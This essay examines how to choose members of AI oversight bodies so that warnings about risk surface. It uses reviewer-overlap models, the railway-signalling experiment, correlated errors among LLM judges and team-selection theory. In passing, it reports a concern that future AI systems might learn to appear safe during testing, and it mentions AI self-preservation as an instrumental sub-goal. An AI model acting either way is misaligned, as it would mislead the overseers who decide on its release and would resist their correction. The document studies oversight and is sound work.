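# Choosing the Members of AI Oversight Bodies So That Dissent About Risk Is Heard

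## What oversight bodies are for and how a warning can be lost

An AI oversight body is a group that reviews an AI developer's decisions or systems for risk. Some of these bodies can only advise, while others can block a decision. They exist because the people who build a system may overlook a danger in it, or play it down when a release date is at stake. Whoever appoints the members can pick the strongest candidates one at a time, or choose them as a set so that each covers something the others would miss. The question is whether choosing them as a set catches more problems.

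Individual selection means ranking candidates by their own merit and taking the top ones. Complementary selection means choosing members for what each adds to the others, so that the group overlooks as little as possible. Suppose the three best-qualified candidates for a three-seat body are all known for testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Individual selection would seat all three, while complementary selection might seat one of them with two lower-ranked candidates, a biosecurity specialist and someone who has studied how companies override their own safety rules. The second panel could still be worse, for instance if the biosecurity specialist is weak or if the cyberattack risks turn out to be the ones that matter.

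Few researchers have run experiments on AI oversight bodies. Most of the evidence comes from medical screening, boards that review research, and laboratory groups working on problems set by psychologists. This evidence applies to AI oversight bodies only to the extent that they resemble those settings, and in some important respects the resemblance is poor.

### Kinds of oversight body

A company's board of directors may form a safety committee from its own members. Management may set up an internal advisory group of employees, or invite outsiders onto a council that meets a few times a year. Embedded assessors work inside the developer, with access to its staff and systems, but answer to someone else. A government scientific panel advises a regulator or ministry, so its warnings reach the developer only through the state.

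*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines the choices a company faces when it sets up such a board, and much of the analysis concerns whether the members are insiders. Employees get information more easily and better understand how the company works, but senior management can disband their group at will, and they have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome. Outsiders are more independent, but they may need longer to get the facts and learn the company's habits.

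The difference between a body that advises and one that can block is partly a matter of degree. An advisory body's warning changes nothing until somebody else acts on it, while a body with blocking power can stop a release, at least on paper. Schuett and colleagues point out that an outside board gets this power from a contract, and that the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores a binding decision is liability for breaking the contract. Advisers also have some leverage, since they can publish their advice where their terms allow it or resign in public, and the company's employees may threaten to leave. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a binding board. The only one they found in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media content.

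Directors have more power than any of these advisers, since they can replace senior executives. But many work part-time and depend on management for information. A safety committee may therefore have the power to act on a warning but lack the time or information to come up with one itself.

### The three steps

Dissent is a member's open disagreement with the view that the rest of the body or the developer favours. The most important kind for safety is a warning that a system or decision is riskier than the others think. A problem has *surfaced* once a member has noticed it, told the body about it, and got it onto the record or to the people who decide. Those people may read the warning and still release the model, but they can't take the problem into account if it never surfaces.

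The chance that a given problem surfaces is a product of three terms:

P(surfaced) = P(at least one member notices) × P(it is said, given noticed) × P(it is heeded, given said)

"Heeded" here means only that the body takes the warning seriously enough to record it or pass it on. The formula is the chain rule of probability. Each term is conditional on the step before, so the three steps don't have to be independent.

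In an invented example, at least one member notices the problem with probability 0.67, someone then says so with probability 0.6, and the body heeds the warning with probability 0.7. The product is 0.28, so nearly three in four problems go unheeded, even though each step succeeds more often than it fails. If replacing one member with someone who covers a gap raises the first probability to 0.75 and changes nothing else, the product rises to 0.32.

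| Invented body | Notices | Says | Heeds | Surfaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Wider coverage | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Wider coverage, members less ready to speak | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Same coverage, members readier to speak | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

Better coverage helps only up to a limit set by the other two terms. If the members of this body noticed every problem, the product would still be only 0.42. If they noticed no more than before but always spoke up, it would be 0.47. The gain from wider coverage is also easy to lose, because if the middle term, for speaking up, drops from 0.6 to below about 0.54, the new panel surfaces fewer problems than the old one did.

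The third row of the table matters because changing the membership rarely changes only one term. Going by the advantages that Schuett and colleagues list, replacing employees with outsiders should lower the first term, since outsiders see less, and raise the second, since they have less to fear. The third could rise or fall. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that directors and managers take senior people more seriously, so a well-known outsider might be taken more seriously than a junior engineer who understands the system far better.

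Complementary selection can also push the terms in opposite directions. Members who cover different areas overlap less, so whoever notices a flaw is more often the only one who does. If each member who notices a flaw speaks up with probability 0.6, independently of the others, then a flaw that two members have noticed gets reported with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, compared with 0.6 for a flaw that only one has noticed. The 0.84 is probably too high, because people take cues from one another. Still, overlap that adds little to the chance of noticing a flaw may raise the chance that someone reports it. Psychologists study a related difficulty with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the right answer emerges only when members combine facts that each holds alone.

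Rank matters as well. *How do small groups make decisions?* (Chahine, Cristancho and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on group decisions for the committees that judge whether trainee doctors are competent. It describes how a member who sits with several supervisors may be more inclined to say whatever will win approval, and how a leader who is responsible for the decision may give their own position extra weight. Under time pressure, groups may settle for what the pushiest members propose. The review was selective and concerned medical training, so it can only suggest what happens among AI overseers. But an engineer who sits on an internal oversight group with their own manager is in a similar position to the member the review describes.

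The formula doesn't count false alarms, which are concerns raised where there is no real problem. A body that raised every conceivable concern and heeded them all would score a perfect 1, but it would be useless because most of its warnings would be false alarms. Too many false alarms would probably wear out the people who decide, which would lower the third term. A fair comparison between two ways of choosing members therefore has to count false alarms as well as the problems that surface.

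### Why AI risk is a hard case

Forecasters expect the worst AI failures to be rare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. The median expert considered smaller disasters much more likely, giving a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

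Other experts give higher numbers over a shorter period. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see their peers' responses between rounds. In late 2025, their panel of 272 put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming no new safeguards. However, the study used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The figures are also averages, which a few high answers can pull up, and each expert rated only risks within their own expertise.

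An oversight body gets few chances to find out which of its members are good at catching serious problems. Suppose, using invented figures, that one release in twenty has a serious flaw and that a body reviews forty releases. It will see about two serious flaws. A reviewer who catches two-thirds of such flaws has about a 45% chance of catching both, and one who catches half has a 25% chance. Forty reviews are far too few to tell these reviewers apart. This hurts individual selection, which then has to rely on stand-ins for merit such as publications or seniority. It arguably hurts complementary selection more, because that method requires knowing which problems each candidate misses as well as how many.

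Feedback is slow too. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the smaller kind of disaster would come if it came at all, and experts gave even odds that it would happen by 2035. A member who warned of such a danger in 2026 and lost the argument could wait a decade to learn who was right. Lesser incidents might settle some arguments sooner. Some of the forecasters expected warning events to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, though others were less hopeful.

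Experts also disagree about the size of the risk, to a degree that would be unusual in most fields with review boards. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the answers of language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers, who were asked in a 2023 survey how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean 16%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Views may have changed since 2023, but with a range that wide, two well-qualified members of one body could reach opposite conclusions from the same ambiguous test result. The disagreement also makes it easy for colleagues to dismiss a warning as a product of the speaker's general pessimism.

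Profession seems to account for some of this. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. The groups also differed in what they knew. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers were weaker on some of the harder concepts in machine learning. Complementary selection is meant to make use of such differences in knowledge. The survey is weak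 evidence, however, because only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

Researchers differ in what they worry about as well as in how much. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Malicious use came first with 11%. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems keep to human values and stay under human control, got 4%, and existential risk 3%. The paper presents these results as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives, but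 they may show less than that, since a person can assign a real probability to extinction and still name something more immediate as their chief worry.

If ten members were drawn at random from those researchers, of whom 4% have alignment and control as their main worry, there would be about a two-in-three chance (0.96¹⁰) that none of the ten had that main worry. A body that wants such a member therefore has to look for one. Even so, a member who worries about a problem may not be able to spot it, and two members who disagree sharply about the total risk can overlook the same flaw.

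Finally, the developer holds much of the evidence. It runs most of the tests and often decides what goes into the briefing. Saeri and colleagues note that data on many AI risks are limited in any case, and Schuett and colleagues warned in 2023 that future systems might learn to appear safe during testing, which would mislead the developer along with everyone else. A varied membership does little about these problems if all the members read the same briefing. If the briefing leaves out a failed test, the biosecurity specialist and the cyberattack specialist will both miss the failure.

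## When two reviewers miss the same problem

Every member will miss a failed test that the developer leaves out of the briefing, but that is an extreme case. With most problems, one member may catch what another misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of problems. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss exactly the same problems, the pair misses 40% and the second reviewer adds nothing. If they never miss the same problem, the pair misses nothing. Their individual miss rates aren't enough to tell which of these is true.

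In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) built a model that supplies the missing information. They designed it for two techniques for finding faults in one program, such as reading the code and testing it. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that very similar mathematics describes different people making the same mistake at the same task.

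### The difficulty function

Number the possible problems 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let p(i) be the probability that a randomly chosen problem is problem i. Reviewer A's *difficulty function*, θA(i), is the probability that A misses problem i. It is 0 for a problem that A always catches and 1 for a problem that A always misses. A's overall miss rate is the average of θA, with common problems counting for more:

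E[θA] = Σ p(i)·θA(i)

Now add reviewer B, who works separately. The model assumes that, for any given problem, whether A misses it has no bearing on whether B does. Both then miss problem i with probability θA(i)·θB(i), and averaging over all the problems gives

P(both miss) = E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last step is the definition of covariance. The covariance is positive if problems that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. The product E[θA]·E[θB] is the predicted probability that both reviewers miss a problem, assuming their misses are independent.

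If both reviewers are of the same kind, they share one difficulty function θ, and the covariance of θ with itself is its variance:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance in difficulty is never negative, so two reviewers of the same kind do worse than independence predicts unless every problem is equally hard for them. Littlewood and colleagues are certain that no real fault-finding technique meets that condition.

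In an invented example, half of all problems concern cyberattacks and half concern biosecurity. A cyberattack specialist misses 10% of the cyberattack problems and 90% of the biosecurity ones, a biosecurity specialist does the reverse, and a generalist misses 50% of each. All three miss 50% of problems overall, so ranking them by overall miss rate can't distinguish them.

| Pair | Both miss a cyberattack problem | Both miss a biosecurity problem | Both miss, overall |
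| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two cyberattack specialists | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Two generalists | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One specialist of each kind | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If reviewers missed problems independently, the probability that both miss the same problem would be 0.25 for every pair. The covariance is the difference between the actual probability and 0.25. It is +0.16 for the two cyberattack specialists, zero for the generalists and −0.16 for the mixed pair.

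### Why reviewers who never confer still fail together

The two cyberattack specialists in the table may never have met. If the first one misses a randomly chosen problem, the chance that it is a biosecurity problem rises from 50% to 90%, so the chance that the second specialist misses it too rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The chance rises because the first miss is evidence that the problem is hard, not because it influences the second reviewer.

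*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) examines shared failures in software. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side, expecting them to fail on different inputs. The paper's model implies that if some inputs are harder to handle than others, even versions written in complete isolation will fail together more often than independence predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe a 1986 experiment with the same result. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and in a million test cases the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, although some trios were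 worse than some single versions.

Assuming that reviewers err independently is most misleading when they are good overall and their few misses fall on the same hard problems. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues includes a contrived example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs, almost all of them of two kinds. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs. The correct figure is 0.37%, roughly a hundred times higher. For the same reason, two excellent reviewers may be a much weaker safeguard than one would expect from their scores.

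AI systems that judge other systems' answers show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language models on a panel got the same 51 items wrong, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a lower correlation, about 0.25, across 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among models that are individually accurate and among models from the same developer. These results are only about models, but if the same is true of people, choosing candidates by accuracy would tend to produce a panel whose members miss the same things.

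### Reviewers with opposite weak spots

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the earlier model to teams that deliberately work in different ways. The two difficulty functions can then differ, and the covariance can be negative. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged in their 2001 review that, for separately written programs, negative covariance may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. The 2000 paper gives more reason to expect it in fault-finding, since people can aim different techniques at different kinds of fault.

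A mixed pair can be worth having even without negative covariance. The square (θA − θB)² is never negative, so its average isn't either, and expanding it gives

E[θA·θB] ≤ ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²])

The left side is the share of problems that the mixed pair misses. The right side is the average of the share two As would miss and the share two Bs would miss. A mixed pair therefore does at least as well as the worse of the two same-kind pairs. If two As are as good as two Bs, and the difficulty functions differ at all, the mixed pair beats both. But if two As are much better than two Bs, they may also beat the mixed pair, and finding out whether they do requires data.

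### The railway-signalling experiment

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to data from an experiment on railway-signalling software that predated the model. This software has to prevent accidents such as a set of points moving while a train is crossing it. Checkers look for faults by reading the code and comparing it with the signalling rules, while testers operate a simulated railway to see whether the software ever allows something unsafe or blocks something safe.

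The researchers recruited 88 students, trained some as checkers and the others as testers, and gave them two simulated programs. Each program contained eight planted faults, all of which either method could find. After exclusions, the analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. For each fault, the researchers estimated θA as the share of checkers who missed it and θB as the share of testers who missed it. For some faults, the two shares differed widely. In Program 2, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another.

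| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

If their misses were independent, two checkers on Program 2 would both miss 0.440² = 0.193 of the faults, and the variance of 0.060 raises this to 0.253. A checker and a tester would both miss 0.440 × 0.493 = 0.217, and the covariance of −0.038 lowers this to 0.179. Replacing the second checker with a tester, who is individually the weaker reviewer, therefore cuts the share of missed faults by more than a quarter. On Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive (+0.004), and the mixed pair still missed fewer faults than two checkers, but by a smaller margin. Someone choosing reviewers by individual performance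 would have picked two checkers for both programs.

The students worked alone, and the researchers combined their results into pairs afterwards. The advantage may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Shryane (2003), in *Human Error in the Design of a Safety-Critical System*, reports what appears to be the same experiment with 85 of the 88 students included. On average, two checkers found 80% of the faults, two testers found 71%, and one of each found 82%. The two-point gap between the mixed pair and the two checkers was not statistically significant. The participants were also novices working on a simplified task, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much experts would gain.

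Shryane's results give some idea of where complementary strengths come from. Checkers missed 47% of the faults that made the railway unsafe and 32% of those that only made it needlessly restrictive. Testers missed 29% of the unsafe faults and 70% of the restrictive ones. Shryane suggests that a checker can see a superfluous restriction in the code, whereas a tester has to find it by trying out parts of the railway unrelated to the route under test. Telling participants to concentrate on one type of fault made no significant difference. Students with higher verbal and spatial ability found more faults, but pairs whose members differed in ability, personality or cognitive style found hardly any more together than other pairs.

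Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) similarly concluded that minor differences in programmers' working environments would do little to reduce shared failures among separately written programs. This gives an oversight body some reason to care more about whether its members examine a system in different ways than about whether they have different temperaments. For example, one member might read the developer's safety argument while another attacks the model directly.

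### When two of the same kind do better

Littlewood and colleagues also describe a case in which a mixed pair does slightly worse than two testers. Four of the sixteen planted faults involved "sub-routes", labels that record which way a train may cross a section of track. Checkers missed 70% of these and testers only 29%. On the other twelve faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. They then considered a new program in which sub-route faults made up half of the total. They calculated that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, even though the covariance was still negative, at −0.0235. Testers are so much better at finding sub-route faults that, once these are common enough, replacing one of two testers with a checker slightly increases the share of faults the pair misses.

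However, this calculation treats all the faults within a class as equally hard. Leaving out the variance within each class makes pairs of the same kind look better than they are, as the paper acknowledges. When the sixteen individual faults get the same half-and-half weighting, the mixed pair wins instead, missing 19.5% while two testers miss 23.4%.

The principle still holds if the mix of faults is more lopsided. If three-quarters of the faults were sub-route faults, the figures for individual faults imply that two testers would miss 16.3% and a mixed pair would miss 20.0%, again with a negative covariance. The same could happen on an AI oversight body if most of the serious problems it reviewed were about cyberattacks. Two cyberattack specialists might then catch more than one of them paired with a biosecurity specialist, however little the mixed pair overlapped.

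### Applying the model to people who review AI systems

Using the model on an oversight body would require estimating how common each problem is, how likely each member is to miss it, and how much the members overlap in the problems they find hard. Making these estimates for individual problems is close to impossible. Once someone has found a particular flaw or heard about it, they can't be tested on it as if it were new, so nobody can measure how often they would miss it. The railway researchers got around this by giving the same faults to dozens of students and treating the students as interchangeable. Board members aren't interchangeable, and a specific flaw may turn up in only one real system.

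Classes of problem are easier. A member can review many different examples of, say, misleading test results or weak safeguards, and past incidents give at least a rough idea of how common each class is. The probability that both members miss a problem is then

P(both miss) = Σ p(c)·θA(c)·θB(c) + average covariance within classes

where p(c) is the share of problems in class c, and θA(c) and θB(c) are the members' miss rates for that class. The last term drops out if, within each class, the problems that are hard for A are no harder than usual for B. This was nearly true of the sub-route grouping. Across both railway programs, the class averages implied that a mixed pair would miss 18.8% of faults, and the full data gave 18.9%.

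Other groupings can be much less accurate. In Shryane's data, the true covariance between checkers and testers was −0.0127. Grouping the faults by the signalling rule they broke gave −0.0010, which hides nearly all of the benefit from mixing. Grouping them by whether they affected safety or efficiency gave −0.0148, which slightly exaggerates the benefit. Someone who sorted AI problems into the wrong classes could therefore conclude that two members tended to miss the same problems when they didn't.

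One way to measure the miss rates is to plant known flaws and see which reviewers find them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of four types in 30 scientific papers and had AI systems review them. On the astrophysics papers, two of the twelve systems caught almost the same number of errors. GPT-5.5, working from detailed instructions, caught 61.3%, and Claude Code, an agent that could also run its own calculations, caught 61.0%.

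| Share of planted errors caught | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Mathematical | 75.6% | 71.4% |
| General | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| Citation | 18.2% | 26.7% |

Pairing the two systems would probably achieve little, even though these profiles look complementary. If the four types are equally common and there is no covariance within classes, the class formula predicts that the mixed pair would miss about 20% of the errors, compared with about 21% for two copies of either system and 15% if their misses were independent. The gain is small because both systems miss most of the citation errors. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 46.7% of those errors, so part of the difficulty was the material the reviewers had to work with.

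Such profiles need a lot of data. In the same benchmark, the astrophysics papers contained about 44 planted errors of each type, and the figures in the table still have margins of error of 8 to 16 percentage points either way. Human reviewers would tire long before working through that many flaws of every type. The profiles also don't necessarily carry over from one field to another. On machine-learning papers, for example, the system that read the cited papers lost its lead on citation errors.

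Some problems also matter more than others. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formulas hold if each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail. For AI oversight, the natural equivalent is to weight each class by the harm its problems could do, but the surveys of AI experts suggest that members would struggle to agree on the weights.

The model doesn't count false alarms, which matter for a real body. Zubeldia and colleagues measured these separately by giving their systems clean copies of the papers. The model also assumes that reviewers work alone. Members who talk before forming a view may lead one another to the same mistake, which would raise the pair's miss rate above what the formula gives.

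Finally, the model counts a problem as caught if either reviewer finds it. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues shows that when two out of three reviewers have to agree, a varied trio can do worse than three of the same kind. For example, two of the invented cyberattack specialists and one biosecurity specialist would catch 92% of the biosecurity problems if only one member had to find each problem, but only about 17% if two had to find it independently.

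## Choosing members one at a time or as a set

An appointer who has more than two candidates has to compare whole groups. Let g(T) be the value of a group T. For a body that needs to notice problems, g(T) can be the probability that at least one member notices a randomly chosen problem. If the members work separately and θⱼ(i) is the probability that member j misses problem i, then

g(T) = 1 − Σ p(i) · (product of θⱼ(i) over all members j in T)

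Filling k seats means finding the set T of k candidates with the largest g(T). Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, treat team selection this way and ask when an appointer needs only one score per candidate.

### Four candidates

Suppose an oversight body faces three equally common types of problem: an AI model behaves deceptively, people misuse it, or the developer skips a safety procedure. Four candidates notice these problems at different rates.

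| Candidate | Deceptive behaviour | Misuse | Skipped procedure | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50.0% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 20% | 46.7% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 30% | 43.3% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 80% | 36.7% |

Suppose also that candidates' misses are independent within each type. Individual selection for two seats picks A and B. They both miss a deceptive model with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so at least one notices it 96% of the time. The same calculation gives these results for the other types and groups.

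| Members | Deceptive behaviour | Misuse | Skipped procedure | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 96.0% | 70.0% | 36.0% | 67.3% |
| A and D | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |
| C and D | 28.0% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
| A, B and C | 96.8% | 94.0% | 55.2% | 82.0% |
| A, C and D | 85.6% | 92.0% | 88.8% | 88.8% |

The best of the six possible pairs is A with D, the lowest scorer. Adding B to A would raise the share of problems noticed by 17.3 percentage points, while adding D raises it by 25.3, nearly all of it from skipped procedures. With three seats, the top three scorers (A, B and C) miss 18.0% of problems, while A, C and D miss 11.2%.

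Different strengths alone don't make a good pair, though. The best pair includes the top scorer. C and D have quite different strengths, but they are the worst pair because neither is very good at spotting deception.

### When contributions overlap

An appointer can rely on individual scores alone if members' contributions simply add up. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a relay team, where a coach would pick the fastest runners. The team's time is roughly the sum of the runners' times, so each runner contributes the same amount whoever else is running. Some oversight work is like this. If members divide up a pile of incident reports to read, the appointer should choose the fastest readers.

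Contributions overlap when two members can notice the same problem, since the second one to notice it adds nothing to g. The mathematical term for this kind of overlap is *submodularity*. A function g is submodular if, for any group S, any smaller group R contained in S, and any candidate x outside S,

g(S with x) − g(S) ≤ g(R with x) − g(R)

Nobody adds more to a group than they would add to a smaller part of that group. If the two amounts are always equal, contributions add up. In the example, D notices 36.7% of problems alone, adds 25.3 percentage points to A, and adds 16.1 to A and C together.

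The probability that at least one member notices a problem is submodular, as long as each member notices the same things whoever else is on the body. A new member raises that probability only by noticing problems that everyone else misses, and adding other members can't make those problems more likely. This is true even if the members' misses are correlated.

It may fail when members need one another to see a problem. Suppose one member knows that the developer changed a safety test and another knows why the change matters. Neither would raise the alarm alone, so the second adds more to a group that includes the first than to one that doesn't. Kleinberg and Raghu call this effect synergy, and the rules below don't apply to it.

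### Adding one member at a time

Greedy selection is a simple way to choose members as a set. The appointer starts with the best individual, then keeps adding whoever contributes most to the group chosen so far until the seats are full. In the example, this selects A, then D, then C, which happens to be the best possible trio.

Greedy selection doesn't always find the best group. However, *A Test Score Based Approach to Stochastic Submodular Optimization* (Sekar, Vojnovic and Yun, 2016) cites a 1978 proof that it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value. The proof requires that g be submodular, that adding a member never lower g, and that an empty body have a value of zero. The number of seats must also be the only restriction on who can serve together.

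Suppose the group chosen so far falls short of the best possible k-member group by some gap. Adding all k members of that best group would close the gap. Because each person contributes less as the group grows, their separate contributions add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is always less than 1/e. The guarantee is somewhat better for small bodies, where greedy selection closes at least 75% of the original gap for two seats and 70% for three.

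Greedy selection can choose a worse pair when one candidate is a good generalist. Suppose the candidates are the cyberattack and biosecurity specialists from the earlier example, who each notice 90% of problems in their own field and 10% in the other, and a generalist who notices 51% in each. The generalist has the highest individual score, so greedy selection picks the generalist first and then adds one of the specialists. Together they notice 75.5% of problems, whereas the two specialists would have noticed 91%.

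With two seats, greedy selection never does worse than taking the top two scorers, because both methods start with the same person and greedy selection then picks the best partner. With three or more seats, it can occasionally do worse. An appointer with a short list could avoid this by checking every possible group. Thirty candidates for five seats make 142,506 groups, which a computer can compare almost instantly. It is harder to learn enough about the candidates to calculate g for any group.

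The guarantee also depends on g measuring the right thing. Adding a member can make a real body less valuable if the newcomer constantly raises false alarms or makes others less willing to talk. And g gives full credit when only one member notices a problem, even though that member may keep quiet.

### Whether a better individual score would do

Kleinberg and Raghu looked for a way to keep the convenience of individual scores. They started with contests, in which members work independently and only the best result counts. An oversight body is a little like such a contest if its value depends on the most important flaw any member finds, and if the others can recognise that flaw when they hear it.

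Ranking candidates by their average performance can fail badly in a contest. Suppose some candidates always produce work worth 1.01, while others produce work worth 100 once in a hundred attempts and nothing the rest of the time. The steady candidates have the higher average, 1.01 against 1.00. But the expected best result is 1.01 from five steady candidates and 100 × (1 − 0.99⁵) = 4.90 from five erratic ones. As the erratic candidates' successes become rarer and more valuable, the ratio between the two teams' expected best results approaches five. In general, when there are k seats, the best team's expected best result can be up to k times that of the team chosen by average.

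Kleinberg and Raghu propose scoring each candidate by "potential" instead, meaning the candidate's expected best result in k independent tries. In the example, the steady candidates score 1.01 and the erratic ones 4.90, which ranks them correctly. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that choosing the top k by this score gives a team within a constant factor of the best, however many seats there are.

That constant is just under 30, which is a weak guarantee for a small body. With seven seats, ranking by average has a stronger one, since it is never worse than the best team by more than a factor of seven. The true worst case for potential may be much better than 30, but Kleinberg and Raghu also show that no individual score can guarantee getting closer to the best team than a factor of 9/8.

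A candidate's value depends on who else is available. Suppose there are two seats. A safe candidate always produces 1, and a risky one produces 4/3 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the other seat goes to someone who produces 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, the safe candidate is the better choice, because the expected best result is 1.5 rather than 1.33. If the other seat goes to a second safe candidate, the risky one is better, with 1.17 rather than 1. A score based on each person alone must rank the safe and risky candidates the same way in both cases.

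Sekar and colleagues extended the approach to many other measures of team performance, as long as the candidates' results are independent. This condition rarely holds when everyone reviews the same system, since reviewers often find the same problems hard. Potential also wouldn't help in the four-candidate example, where each candidate either notices a problem or doesn't. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is then 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, where m is the candidate's average, so ranking candidates by potential gives the same order as ranking them by average.

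Individual scores work less well for a body that needs broad coverage. Kleinberg and Raghu consider candidates who each bring a set of perspectives, and they value a team by the number of distinct perspectives it has. In their example, candidates come in families of near-duplicates. For a five-seat team, each family has its own six perspectives, and each member has five of them. Five members of one family have at most six perspectives between them, while five candidates from different families have 25. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that for any rule for scoring individuals, there is some pool of candidates in which the top scorers all come from one family, even though a team from different families was available. The factor by which the top scorers fall short grows roughly in proportion to the number of seats.

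If we replace "perspectives" with "problems a member would notice", this becomes an extreme case of the oversight model, in which every miss rate is 0 or 1. So no individual score can reliably produce a body with good coverage. This is a worst-case result about pools built to defeat the rule. In an ordinary pool, the top scorers might cover most problems well. But pools of AI safety candidates could easily contain families of this kind, for instance if many candidates trained in the same few research groups.

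### Hong and Page's simulation

The most famous argument for varied groups comes from a computer simulation that Hong and Page (2004) described in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The simulation placed 2,000 possible solutions on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a search rule made up of three step lengths between 1 and 12 in a fixed order. For each length in turn, the solver checked the solution that many places ahead and moved there if its value was higher. It stopped when none of its steps led to a higher value. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when none of them could improve on the result.

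Hong and Page scored all 1,320 possible solvers individually, then compared the ten best with ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the ten best reached an average value of 92.56 and the random ten reached 94.53. When step lengths could go up to 20, the gap widened, with the ten best averaging 93.52 and the random ten 96.08. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability". The best solvers tended to share step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

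However, the members of the random groups were only slightly less able than the best solvers. In a run that Hong and Page describe as representative, solvers working alone scored from 84.3 to 87.3. The ten best averaged 87.1, and the ten chosen at random averaged 85.6. Candidates for a real oversight body probably differ much more in ability, in which case choosing at random would lower the group's average ability more.

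Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain the simulation. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that every other solution can be improved by at least one solver, and that there is a single best solver. Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group beats a group of the same size made up of the best performers from a larger random draw.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

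The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem can fail when two solutions are equally good, because one solver may swap the first for the second without improving anything, and the whole group can get stuck. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value fixes this.

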